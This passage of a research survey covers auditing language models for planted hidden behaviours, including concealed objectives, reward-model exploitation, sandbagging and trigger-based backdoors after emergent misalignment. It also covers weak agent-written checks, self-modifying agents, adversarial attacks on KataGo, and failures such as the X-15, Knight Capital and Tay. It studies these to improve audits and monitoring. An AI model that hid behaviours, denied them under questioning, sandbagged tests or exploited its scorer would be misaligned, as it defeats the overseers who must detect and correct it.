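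### Hidden behaviours in language models

Auditing a language model is harder, because its weights are too numerous to read one by one and no protocol covers all of its answers. Researchers plant a behaviour in a model through extra training and then ask auditors to find out what is wrong. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and gave four teams different levels of access to it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective. Such contests are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't take part again.

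Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, which can start afresh as often as necessary. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or passing off fake solutions to programming problems as complete. They also trained the models not to admit to their behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the planted behaviour at the end of each investigation.

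With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of investigations. The most useful tool, which used a second language model to write many fragments of text for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Tools that used the model's internal activations helped less. They raised success from about 40 to 47 percent on average on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly less successful on models with the strongest training against confession. One such tool pushed models towards honesty, but they then often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

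One behaviour was much easier to find with the right tool. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An auditor who doesn't claim to work at Anthropic will see nothing unusual, and the agent rarely found this behaviour through conversation. One tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation instead of its own. The users it wrote often mentioned working at Anthropic, because such users had appeared in its training data. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

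The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had planted a behaviour. Some models had learned theirs from documents that described it, and others from sample conversations that showed it. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51 percent of investigations of the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and been trained most strongly not to confess, it succeeded in 22 percent. In that group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points.

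These auditors knew that every model had something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute in which the auditors could not assume this. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning that they did worse on certain tests than they could have. The other three were healthy but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the auditors. A second team spent 160 person-hours questioning the models and examining their activations. It classified one model correctly, flagging all three healthy models and missing one that sandbagged. After 80 more person-hours, in which it could also train the models, it got two right, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin tosses.

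Five models from one contest are too few to estimate an error rate, and a team actively trying to mislead auditors probably creates harder cases than an accident would. Taylor and colleagues also found that training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved healthy models too, so it could not reliably tell them apart. The time these audits took is also a problem, since the first phase alone used 32 person-hours per model and Composer can change every five hours. Some language models also recognise tests and behave differently in them, which makes a good result weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use.

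### Whether agents notice their own failures

If auditors are slow and miss faults, built-in alarms that report when something goes wrong would help. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested whether AI agents build such alarms into their own programs. An agent wrote a program for a task, ran it, studied the failures and revised the code over several rounds, keeping a new version only if it did the task better. It was also instructed to write checks on whatever the program relied on.

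The finished program then ran without the agent while the researchers changed its surroundings. The test settings were three computer games (Seaquest, Kangaroo and Craftax), a simulated online service that has to add and remove servers as demand changes, and AppWorld, a collection of simulated apps from which the program compiled a daily report. The researchers generally counted a program as failed if it kept less than half of its original score.

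The table gives results for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The "outcome rule" is a single extra check that raises an alarm when the number of successes falls below half the usual number. The "general monitor" learns the normal range of many recorded quantities and raises an alarm when any of them leaves that range.

| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the outcome rule | Missed by the general monitor |
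|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Online service | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | not available | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

One of the Seaquest programs shows how a check can miss a complete failure. The player steers a submarine that rescues divers, and the program checked that the number of divers on board went up by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. The researchers then made the divers swim away. Rescues fell to zero, but the program raised no alarm because the submarine never reached a diver and so the check never ran.

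The outcome rule did well partly because it closely resembles the definition of failure. This makes it less impressive as a detector, but it also shows that the agents had left out a simple check. The rule works only where the program can detect its own successes. An AppWorld program has no way to check whether its report is correct, so it has no outcome to count. Like other monitors, the rule also raises an alarm only after something has gone wrong.

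The general monitor had low miss rates, but it also raised many false alarms. In the first three tasks, it raised an alarm in more than half of the cases where the surroundings had changed but the program still worked. In Craftax, it raised one on 68 percent of the days when nothing had changed.

The agents could write better checks. The standard instructions for Seaquest did not mention that an alarm would call the agent back to repair the program. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph saying that only a broken check would do so, and had Codex write new programs. The share of failures that the checks missed fell from 69 to 6 percent in Seaquest and from 95 to 0 percent in AppWorld. All of the new Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening, which none of the earlier ones had done. In AppWorld, the new programs compared answers from independent requests to the apps. The researchers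 had predicted in writing that Codex would keep missing failures, and they report that they were wrong. Three open models still missed between 84 and 100 percent of failures in AppWorld after reading the same paragraph.

A missed alarm matters because the agents could usually have repaired the program. When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired at least 90 percent of the failures that had raised no alarm. They also replayed ten-day runs of Seaquest in which the surroundings changed before the fourth day. If nobody called the agent, a failing program achieved 35 percent of its normal output. It achieved 46 percent with its own checks and 81 percent with the general monitor. With the program's own checks, a perfect repairer in place of Codex would have added about one percentage point.

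The exact percentages are uncertain because a few changes to the surroundings caused most of the failures. Five changes account for 187 of 295 failures across all the Seaquest programs, and the 95 percent interval for Kangaroo's 55 percent runs from 13 to 91. The Craftax result is based on only eight failures. Still, the pattern has a plausible cause, because the agents kept or discarded versions by task score alone. A version with useless checks was therefore as likely to survive as one with good checks. The same would be true of any self-modifying system whose gate measures only performance.

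### Tests that repeat the mistake

An agent's tests can also miss faults because the same agent wrote the code. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave coding agents 17 tasks from finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. The agents could run and revise their code before submitting it. The researchers then studied 249 runs in which the submitted code failed an independent evaluation.

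In 73 percent of these runs, the agent's tests did not cover enough of the task. In 70 percent, the agent relied on general consistency checks, which a wrong calculation can also pass. In 28.5 percent, the tests contained the same error as the code. For example, if an agent uses the same misremembered formula in the program and to calculate the expected answer, the two results will match, and more tests of this kind will only make the agent more confident.

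One remedy is to have a separate agent write the tests. Hamdi and colleagues tried this in an exploratory experiment and estimated that three attempts at the same task would all succeed 88.8 percent of the time, compared with at most 78.8 percent for any single-agent arrangement. A separate agent won't necessarily repeat the first agent's mistakes, but it still can, particularly if both run on the same model.

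Tests written by an agent can also reject good work. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 language models to write programs that decide whether a solution to a task is acceptable, then tried these programs on almost 5,000 solutions whose correctness was known. Depending on the model, the programs rejected between 79 and 96 percent of the bad solutions but accepted only 21 to 70 percent of the good ones. In the records analysed, about nine in ten of the wrong rejections came from programs that rejected everything.

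In one case, the model wrote a list of permitted operations for handling a bank customer's request. The list left out a harmless database query that the rules of the task allowed. The model's own test solutions also left out the query, so they could not reveal the omission, and the model never confirmed that any correct solution would pass. The finished program rejected all nine correct solutions, which would make it useless as a gate, though still sound. A single test with an independently written correct solution could have exposed the mistake.

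People make such errors too. Before the experiment, the researchers examined the official checking programs of their benchmarks and had to discard 45 of 267 tasks because of defects in these programs. In 35 cases, the official program counted skipped tests as passed.

### Faults that nobody planted

Engineers can use these results to estimate how many faults remain only if they assume that the other faults are as easy to find as the planted ones. Under that assumption, an auditor that finds 16 of 18 planted faults would find about 89 percent of all faults.

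Nusrat and Nusrat discovered by accident that a perfect score on planted flaws can wrongly suggest that no flaws remain. In a pilot study, they planted the missing jawbone rule in four networks, and Claude found it in all four. The same networks also had a flaw that nobody had intended. When a request's only problem was that it named a structure absent from the patient's records, they sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time. Claude did not report this flaw in any of the networks. All four came from the same training recipe, so they provide one example of an unplanted flaw rather than four, but the flaw was serious, and it occurred in a network with only 433 parameters.

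Planted behaviours in language models may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the extra training used to plant them changes only a small part of a model's internal activity, whereas a behaviour that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) used seven methods to plant behaviours in 61 small models. The method strongly affected how easily tools could detect the behaviour from the model's internal activity. More realistic methods, which mixed the behaviour into the model's normal training, often made it harder to detect.

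Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined models that other researchers had released for such experiments and found that some had lost part of their ability to hold a normal conversation. One tool for reading a model's internal activity worked better on models that had kept more of their general abilities, so damage may have made some planted behaviours harder to find. Some models barely show the behaviour planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench, and only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an unmodified model.

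*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help auditors find planted behaviours help as much with behaviours that arise naturally. An auditor that misses planted faults will probably miss real ones too, but finding every planted fault shows only that an auditor can find the kinds of faults the experimenters thought of.

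## Experiments on repairing learning systems and what the repairs break

Repairing a fault in a neural network without breaking what already works is hard because the network uses the same weights for many different inputs. In some experiments the repairs broke almost as much as they fixed, and in others they did almost no measurable damage.

### Why corrections spread

A system with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, already has this problem. It computes its output from an input (x₁, x₂) as

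w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Suppose the output for the input (1, 0) is too low by 1. The smallest change that corrects it adds 1 to w₁ and leaves w₂ unchanged. The output for (0.8, 0.6) then rises by 0.8, even if it was right before. The output for (0, 1) stays the same because its first component is 0. Researchers call this side effect interference, and it grows with the overlap between the two inputs.

An engineer who notices the new error at (0.8, 0.6) might correct it in the same way, with the smallest weight change that lowers that output by 0.8. This subtracts 0.64 from w₁ and 0.48 from w₂. The output for (0.8, 0.6) is right again, but (1, 0) has lost 64 percent of its correction, and the output for (0, 1) is now too low by 0.48. Solving for (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) together gets both right by adding 1 to the original w₁ and subtracting 1.33 from the original w₂. The output for (0, 1) is then too low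 by 1.33, because no values of the two weights give the right output for all three inputs.

A large network has so many weights that a correction can often leave a given list of other outputs unchanged. Networks behave almost linearly when their weights change very slightly, so the reasoning for linear models also applies to small corrections. But the overlap between two inputs is much harder to see in a large network, because it depends on which weights they both rely on, and inputs that look unrelated to a person may share many.

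A network forgets when interference builds up over many updates. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that included the number 1, then on sums that included 2, and it quickly lost the first set as it learned the second. Developers of continual-learning systems reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data, or by penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Both methods protect only abilities that the developers have kept examples of or measured, so a network can still lose the ability to handle a rare but critical case without anyone noticing.

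### Sixteen ways to fix an image classifier

Testers have to compare two versions case by case to see such losses. The negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that a system got right before an update and wrong after it. If a network classifies 90 of 100 pictures correctly, and an update corrects five errors but introduces three new ones, its accuracy rises to 92 percent and its negative flip rate is 3 percent.

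In *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, You, Mo and colleagues (2025) compared 16 repair methods on five image classifiers with 8 to 249 layers. They repaired each network with one set of images and measured the results on another. The table gives averages for three groups of methods.

| What the method changes | Mistakes repaired | Negative flip rate | Relative change in accuracy |
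|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network, by further training | 14.8% | 1.9% | +0.17% |
| Selected neurons | 7.3% | 1.7% | −1.01% |
| Selected layers | 6.0% | 0.9% | −0.50% |

The repair figures are shares of the pictures that the network originally got wrong, while the negative flip rate is a share of all pictures, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. For example, a method called Editable Training repaired 36 percent of the mistakes and had a negative flip rate of 12 percent. On a test set of 10,000 pictures, about 3,450 of which the network had got wrong, both figures come to roughly 1,250 pictures. Accuracy stayed at about 65.5 percent, although a quarter of all the answers had changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

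The more a method changed the network, the more it generally repaired and the more it broke. GenMuNN, among the methods that changed the network least, broke practically nothing but also repaired nothing on four of the five networks. Only 11 of 63 combinations of method and network repaired more than 5 percent of the mistakes without lowering accuracy.

The methods also worked worse on larger networks. Apricot repaired over 70 percent of the mistakes of the smallest network, which reads handwritten digits, with a negative flip rate of only 0.4 percent. On the largest network, it reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent. It also took up to 227 hours for one repair, which is too slow for a model that changes every five hours.

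Some repairs damaged properties that an accuracy test doesn't measure. A method called 3M-DNN made a face classifier's treatment of racial groups 44 percent more unequal. INNER reduced that inequality by 34 percent, but when it repaired the digit network, the share of attacks using small pixel changes that succeeded rose from about 81 to 99.7 percent. No method did best on every measure. In work by You and colleagues, running the old network alongside the repaired one and combining their answers reduced the side effects but did not remove their cause.

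### How a self-editing agent improves

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits the program code around a language model, whose weights stay frozen. It keeps an archive of its own versions. In each round it picks a version, favoring those with high scores, and usually selects a random task that this version failed. A reasoning model reads the failure log and proposes a general improvement, which the chosen version then makes to its own code. If the new version works, the system tests it and may add it to the archive.

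*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analysed the public logs of six runs. In the main run on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, a typical edit repaired about 7 tasks and broke about 6 of 58. With q at about 6/7, the formula 1/(1 − q) gives about seven repairs for every failure permanently removed, compared with 1.3 fixes per bug at the worst error rate for operating systems. The comparison is rough because each version was tested only once and some tasks pass or fail by chance.

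He also tested whether an edit was especially likely to repair the failure that prompted it. The system picks that failure at random, so the version's other failures are a fair comparison. Of 145 edits, 12 (8.3 percent) repaired the failure that prompted them, when about 16 would be expected by chance. The repair rate for the other failures was 11.6 percent, a difference well within chance. The test would probably have detected an advantage of eight percentage points.

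The feedback may still have been useful, because the proposals were supposed to be general, and an edit that helps equally with all failures shows no special effect on any one of them. But a developer who shows such a system a critical bug can't assume that its next edit will remove that bug.

The score nevertheless rose from 20 to 50 percent, and selection alone could account for the rise. After allowing for chance variation in the test, He estimates that the effects of the edits had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. If ten edits have no effect on average but vary this much, the best one will typically raise the score by about 10 points. The system can keep that version, try ten more edits on it and repeat the process. In simulations where the average edit had no effect, the median best score was 51 percent. In a real run that always edited the latest working version, without selecting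 by score, the score never exceeded 23.3 percent in 80 rounds.

This kind of selection is based only on the total, so it will keep an edit that repairs ten trivial tasks and breaks one that someone's life depends on.

In a separate experiment, He had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, rewrite its own instructions after seeing one of its wrong answers and the right one. Of 27 edits, 14 repaired the question shown, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But the average edit repaired about 10 of 180 questions and broke about 44. Much of the damage came from edits that rewrote a line about the length and format of answers, which affected every question. In a second experiment, the model could not edit that line, and its edits broke 5 to 7 percent of the right answers instead of 31 percent, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

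### Repairs that run out

Shared parts cause the same problem in memory systems, which store notes from past conversations and add the relevant ones to a language model's prompt. In a self-revising memory system, an AI agent studies the wrong answers, changes how the system stores or retrieves notes, and keeps the change if the score improves. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks individual questions through the revisions of several such systems.

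A good diagnosis made repairs more likely to work but did not reduce their side effects. In two of the systems, 17 of the 28 edits to the stage responsible for most failures raised the score, compared with 1 of the 42 other edits. Both kinds of edit broke roughly 4 to 6 percent of the answers that had been right, because all questions share the same retrieval settings and prompts. For 427 of the 499 broken answers, the edit had changed which notes were retrieved.

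Later revisions repaired fewer questions but continued to break others. The table shows the average number of questions per hundred that a revision repaired and broke on one benchmark, in the early and late halves of each run.

| System | Repaired, early | Repaired, late | Broken, early | Broken, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolveMem | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 8.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
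| MemPro | 6.7 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 5.6 |

In 16 of 18 combinations of system and benchmark, late revisions broke at least as many answers as they repaired. Early edits can remove a cause that many failures share. Later edits then have less to repair, but they still change parts of the system that are used to answer every question.

Many of the recorded repairs weren't real. When Fang and colleagues reran an unchanged system, between 2 and 11 percent of its answers switched between right and wrong. At least half of the accepted improvements were no larger than this variation. They also ran the MemPro versions from before and after late revisions three times each. In only 4 of 98 recorded repairs was the answer wrong every time before the revision and right every time after it. A gate that runs each test once will therefore accept many changes that repaired nothing.

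### Fixes that change too much

Language models also debug ordinary programs, where a fix can be as small as one line. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) planted bugs in working programs, told models to fix them with as few changes as possible, and measured precision, roughly the share of edited lines that the repair needed. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests in 76 percent of cases, but its precision was only 40 percent because it often rewrote code that was already correct. On a harder set of bugs, the newer GPT-5.5 passed in 84 percent of cases with 61 percent precision, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed in 76 percent with 78 percent precision.

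An unnecessary edit gives reviewers another line to check and may change behaviour that no test covers, even if it isn't a fault in itself. In 39 percent of a sample of failed repairs that were partly correct, the model had fixed every original bug but introduced a new error. Giving models the test results and further attempts helped them pass more tests but did not make their edits more precise.

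### A superhuman Go program and its blind spot

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that a second program, trained solely to defeat KataGo, can beat it. Go players capture stones by surrounding them. The second program lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring, and KataGo fails to defend it in time. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without computer help. The attack could work even when KataGo used ten million search steps per move.

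This was a critical fault by the standards of the game, and ordinary play had not exposed it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained attackers defeated all of them, even though people can explain to a novice how to defend the ring.

KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to its training games, and the December 2023 version defended well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker with 6 percent of the computing power that went into KataGo. It won 91 percent of games with a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. Another attacker used a new version of the ring and won 65 percent. The developer added positions from both to the training games, but another attacker, using a larger ring, still won 56 percent of games against the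 May 2024 version.

The next defence was nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to resist it. The final program beat the attackers from earlier rounds, partly because its training data still included games against them. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train that program, won 81 percent of games against it with another kind of ring, but won less often when the program searched more deeply.

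The last defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, but the ring attack still worked. The new network also seems to have lost an old repair. KataGo once played a complicated opening badly, and its developer fixed this by training it on specially constructed positions. The new network's training data did not include those positions, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the weakness in that opening returned.

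The defences made attacks harder, but the program apparently learned to defend particular rings without learning the general rule that people grasp at once. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result in quantum computing. Researchers trained a network that corrects errors in quantum computers to resist an attacking program, and the attacker's success rate fell from 91 to 16 percent. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

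### A narrow change with broad effects

Interference can also affect inputs that seem unrelated to the change. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The resulting model sometimes gave harmful advice or argued that AI should enslave humans, even when the questions were not about code. It gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

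The effect did not appear when the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class, so the code alone did not cause it. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that behaved badly only when the prompt contained a certain trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have seen nothing wrong.

A developer who tested such an update only on programming tasks would have missed the damage, having little reason to ask the model about humanity's future, which seems unrelated to code. But the damage can be easy to repair once someone notices it. Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore a model's normal behaviour.

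### Repairs with few side effects

Other repairs have gone much better. Most of Claude's repairs to the small clinical networks broke no correct decisions. *Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in language models with one to nine billion parameters. These models write code for outdated versions of software libraries because they learned those versions in training.

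Their method, ASTRA, takes a correct solution and finds each position where the model would have written something else or favoured the right choice too weakly. It picks neurons that can shift these choices with a small change and solves one system of linear equations for all the positions together. A repair takes 2.7 seconds and changes, on average, fewer than 1 percent of the neurons of the type it edits. The share of tasks the models solved rose from 20 to 67 percent. When the researchers instead corrected the positions one after another, the success rate fell by 34 percentage points because later corrections undid earlier ones, as in the system with two weights.

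To measure side effects, Gu and colleagues made 132 repairs to each model and tested it on 32 unrelated programming problems after each one. The models' accuracy in predicting the next piece of a correct solution changed by less than one percentage point on average. A measure of how closely their text matched the correct solutions fell by 0.1 and 2 percent for the two larger models and by 4 percent for the smallest, which probably has less spare capacity. Both measures compare text, and the researchers did not run the programs for this check. They also started every repair from the original weights, so the results don't show what a hundred repairs in a row would do. They cite other work in which long series of edits damaged models' general abilities.

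Developers can also screen repairs for regressions before accepting them. He let a small model, Phi-4-mini, make up to three attempts at an edit and kept the first that did not lower the score on a separate set of questions. For edits confined to one part of the instructions, this cut the share of previously right answers that became wrong from 15 to 8 percent.

Fang and colleagues tested each MemPro revision twice, asked an agent to narrow any edit that had broken answers, and accepted the result only if lasting repairs outnumbered lasting losses. Lasting losses per revision fell from 2.5 to 1.4. Accuracy on the development questions reached 92 percent, compared with 87 percent without these steps. On new questions, the gain was not clearly larger than without them, though it varied less from run to run.

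A check that considers only overall accuracy can still miss serious losses on one type of question. In *MORSE*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a self-revising memory for video and accepted revisions only if they improved accuracy on videos that the editing agent had not seen. Accuracy on those videos rose from 68 to 79 percent, and the finished system also beat its rivals on three other benchmarks. But the accuracy check did not limit how many correct answers a revision could turn into wrong ones. Adding the memory system to one language model raised its overall accuracy on a benchmark from 71.7 to 79.4 percent, but lowered its accuracy on one of nine types of question from 94 to 77 percent. If that type were the critical one, the check would need a separate rule to protect it.

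### What the clean repairs had in common

Repairs worked best when many failures shared a cause that an edit could fix. When he planted wrong rules in Qwen3-4B's instructions, such as one to round results to the nearest ten, edits now repaired more than they broke. The average edit repaired about 21 questions and broke about 11. Similarly, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers could patch KataGo by hand against an earlier attack that made it pass too soon, but not against the one involving rings. A program can follow a simple rule about when to pass, but nobody has written a rule that makes a network recognise every dangerous ring.

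It also helped if few other inputs depended on the part being changed. ASTRA favours neurons that are mostly inactive on unrelated text, while the memory systems' agents changed settings that every question used. Smaller edits aren't always safer, though. In experiments by He, restricting edits to one part of the instructions broke slightly fewer right answers than complete rewrites did with Qwen3-4B, but more with Phi-4-mini.

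In the cleanest cases, people could also check the result against a precise standard, such as the written protocol for the clinical networks. In Go the winner is just as clear, but nobody can list all the strategies an opponent might try, and a new attacker searches for those the defence missed.

Most of the clean repairs were single repairs to a frozen version. A self-modifying system needs a long series of repairs, so even a small risk of damage from each one adds up.

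## Adaptive and automated systems that failed in use

When a system fails in ordinary use, investigators have to work out what changed and when, which researchers already know if they planted the fault themselves. Investigators also have to find out why the tests missed the fault and how much harm it did before anyone corrected it. They have done this for a self-adjusting flight controller, a stock-trading program and several AI models.

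### A flight controller that adjusted itself

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. Its tail surfaces steered it by pushing against the air, so a surface movement that turned the plane sharply at low altitude did almost nothing at 250,000 feet. One of the three aircraft had a controller called the MH-96, which compensated by adjusting its own gain, or how far it moved the surfaces to correct a given error in the plane's rotation.

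Too much gain is dangerous. In a simplified model, each correction multiplies the error by

1 − (gain × effectiveness of the surfaces).

If the product in brackets is 0.5, each correction halves the error. Suppose the plane then descends into thicker air, where the surfaces are four times as effective, and the gain stays the same. The product is now 2, so each correction turns the error into an equally large one in the opposite direction. If the product rises above 2, the swings grow until the surfaces are moving as fast as they can, and the oscillation then keeps itself going.

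The MH-96 was designed to stay at the edge of this region. It raised the gain until it detected a small, fast oscillation, and lowered it when the oscillation became too strong. This was a very simple kind of self-modification, since only a few numbers changed and the rule for changing them stayed the same.

Engineers tested the controller thoroughly, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). They tried a prototype on a fighter and connected the real hardware to a full-size X-15 simulator. Seven acceptance flights began in December 1961, and the controller met every requirement in its specification. Nine pilots then used it on 58 more flights. One pilot judged the plane vastly superior to the two X-15s with fixed gains, both above the atmosphere and on re-entry.

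The last of those 58 flights was fatal. The 64 flights before it were too few to establish that such an accident was very unlikely. By the rule of three, 64 flights without a fatal accident show with 95 percent confidence only that the risk is below about 5 percent per flight, even if all the flights were alike.

The tests had also exposed part of the problem. In the simulator, the controller could command the tail surfaces to move faster than they were able to. The same surfaces controlled both pitch (nose up or down) and roll, so a large pitch command could leave no movement available for roll. On two flights, this briefly made the plane uncontrollable in roll.

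### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams's flight plan closely resembled those of the previous two flights. The main difference was an experiment on the right wingtip, which was flying at high altitude for the first time. It had worked without incident at lower altitudes, and engineers assumed it would be safe higher up. NASA (2015) explains that they did not know its commercial motor contained a high-voltage part, which produced electrical arcs in thin air. Nobody had required a test in thin air because the experiment was not critical to the flight.

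The failure then developed in less than four minutes:

1. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor began to arc. The electrical noise resembled the oscillation that the controller was designed to detect, so the controller lowered its gain.
2. The low gain switched off the small rockets that automatically steered the plane above the atmosphere. They came on when the average gain reached 90 percent of its maximum and went off when it fell to 60 percent. No light told Adams that they were off.
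3. Adams switched to manual control of the rockets. He apparently misread an instrument that was in a rarely used mode, and turned the plane further off its heading. It was soon flying sideways, and it began to spin.
4. The spin and the pilot's large commands masked the small oscillation, and the gain rose to its maximum.
5. The plane came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, in an upside-down dive. The air grew thicker but the gain stayed too high, and the tail surfaces began to swing back and forth at their top speed. Seventeen seconds later the plane broke up, and Adams died.

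The controller's gain had therefore been too low on the way up and too high on the way down. A safety monitor meant to detect a broken rotation sensor also failed. It treated the fast spin as a sensor fault and switched off part of the system that was resisting the spin.

The controller was only one of several causes. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, blame management for not requiring environmental tests, and blame both the aircraft's design and ground control for not warning the pilot. Data from the plane became erratic as soon as the arcing began, and Adams reported two malfunction lights 21 seconds later. Ground control still told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin. Barshi and colleagues conclude that he could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission when the malfunctions appeared.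 They also think the final oscillation would probably not have happened if he had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control.

Two NASA engineers, Thompson and Welsh, had reached a similar verdict soon after the accident. They wrote in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that the loss was not due solely to the adaptive controller, but that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved", because it was supposed to work despite such complications. It had functioned as designed, but the designers had not considered this combination of events. Part of the fault was therefore in the specification, and no test against that specification could have revealed it.

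The accident destroyed the only X-15 that carried the MH-96, so nobody repaired the system. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the accident board recommended a heading indicator for the control room and medical screening of pilots for vertigo. The remaining aircraft made eight more successful flights.

Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) reviewed the accident for NASA almost half a century later, in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, and called it the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. They combined modern simulation with a mathematical method from the early twentieth century that predicts when a controller will oscillate. The X-15's designers could have used that method. Orr warned that designers who relied only on simulation today might miss this failure. NASA's engineers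 gave their Space Launch System rocket a simpler adaptive controller, which supplements a fixed-gain one instead of replacing it. In 2013 they tested the adaptive controller on a jet that flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories.

### When removing the new code made things worse

Knight Capital's trading software shows how a fault can lie dormant for years and how a hurried repair can spread it, although the software did not modify itself. The firm's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. An old function in it, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the code, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).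 They did not retest Power Peg, which would now have kept sending orders indefinitely if activated, but nothing activated it for seven years.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg. To activate it, they reused Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. Technicians installed the new code in stages over several days, but one of them missed one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.

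On 1 August the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth still had the old code, so the reused flag activated Power Peg there. A test on any updated server would have passed, because the failure required both the old code and the flag's new meaning. Knight lost over $460 million after 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades involving 397 million shares in about 45 minutes.

From about 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. When trading began, senior employees saw large positions building in an account with a $2 million limit, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Exceeding the limit did not stop trading.

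Knight's technicians then tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working. Orders continued to arrive with the flag set, and those servers still had Power Peg, so all eight could now send endless orders.

Rolling back to the previous version is a standard way to repair a faulty update. It failed here because the orders sent to the old code had changed in the meantime. A self-modifying system could have the same problem if engineers restored its old weights but left new memories or instructions in place.

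Knight had also missed a chance to improve its safeguards. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. KataGo's early defences had the same weakness, since they protected against attacks already seen but not against related ones.

### Sixteen hours of Tay

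Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It was meant to learn from conversations with young Americans, and within hours it was posting racist messages and praise for Hitler. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and 96,000 posts.

Microsoft had carried out user studies and stress tests before releasing Tay. It also had experience with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot with about 40 million users in China. Microsoft's Peter Lee wrote afterwards that a group of users had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack, and that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but not this one. XiaoIce's good record was weak evidence about Tay because the operational profile was different, as it is when a self-driving car moves to a new city.

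It isn't clear how much of this failure came from learning. Users could tell Tay to repeat a sentence, and it produced some of its worst posts that way. A chatbot that couldn't learn but had the same function would have repeated those sentences too. Microsoft never published a technical account that would let outsiders separate the effects of learning from those of the repeat function.

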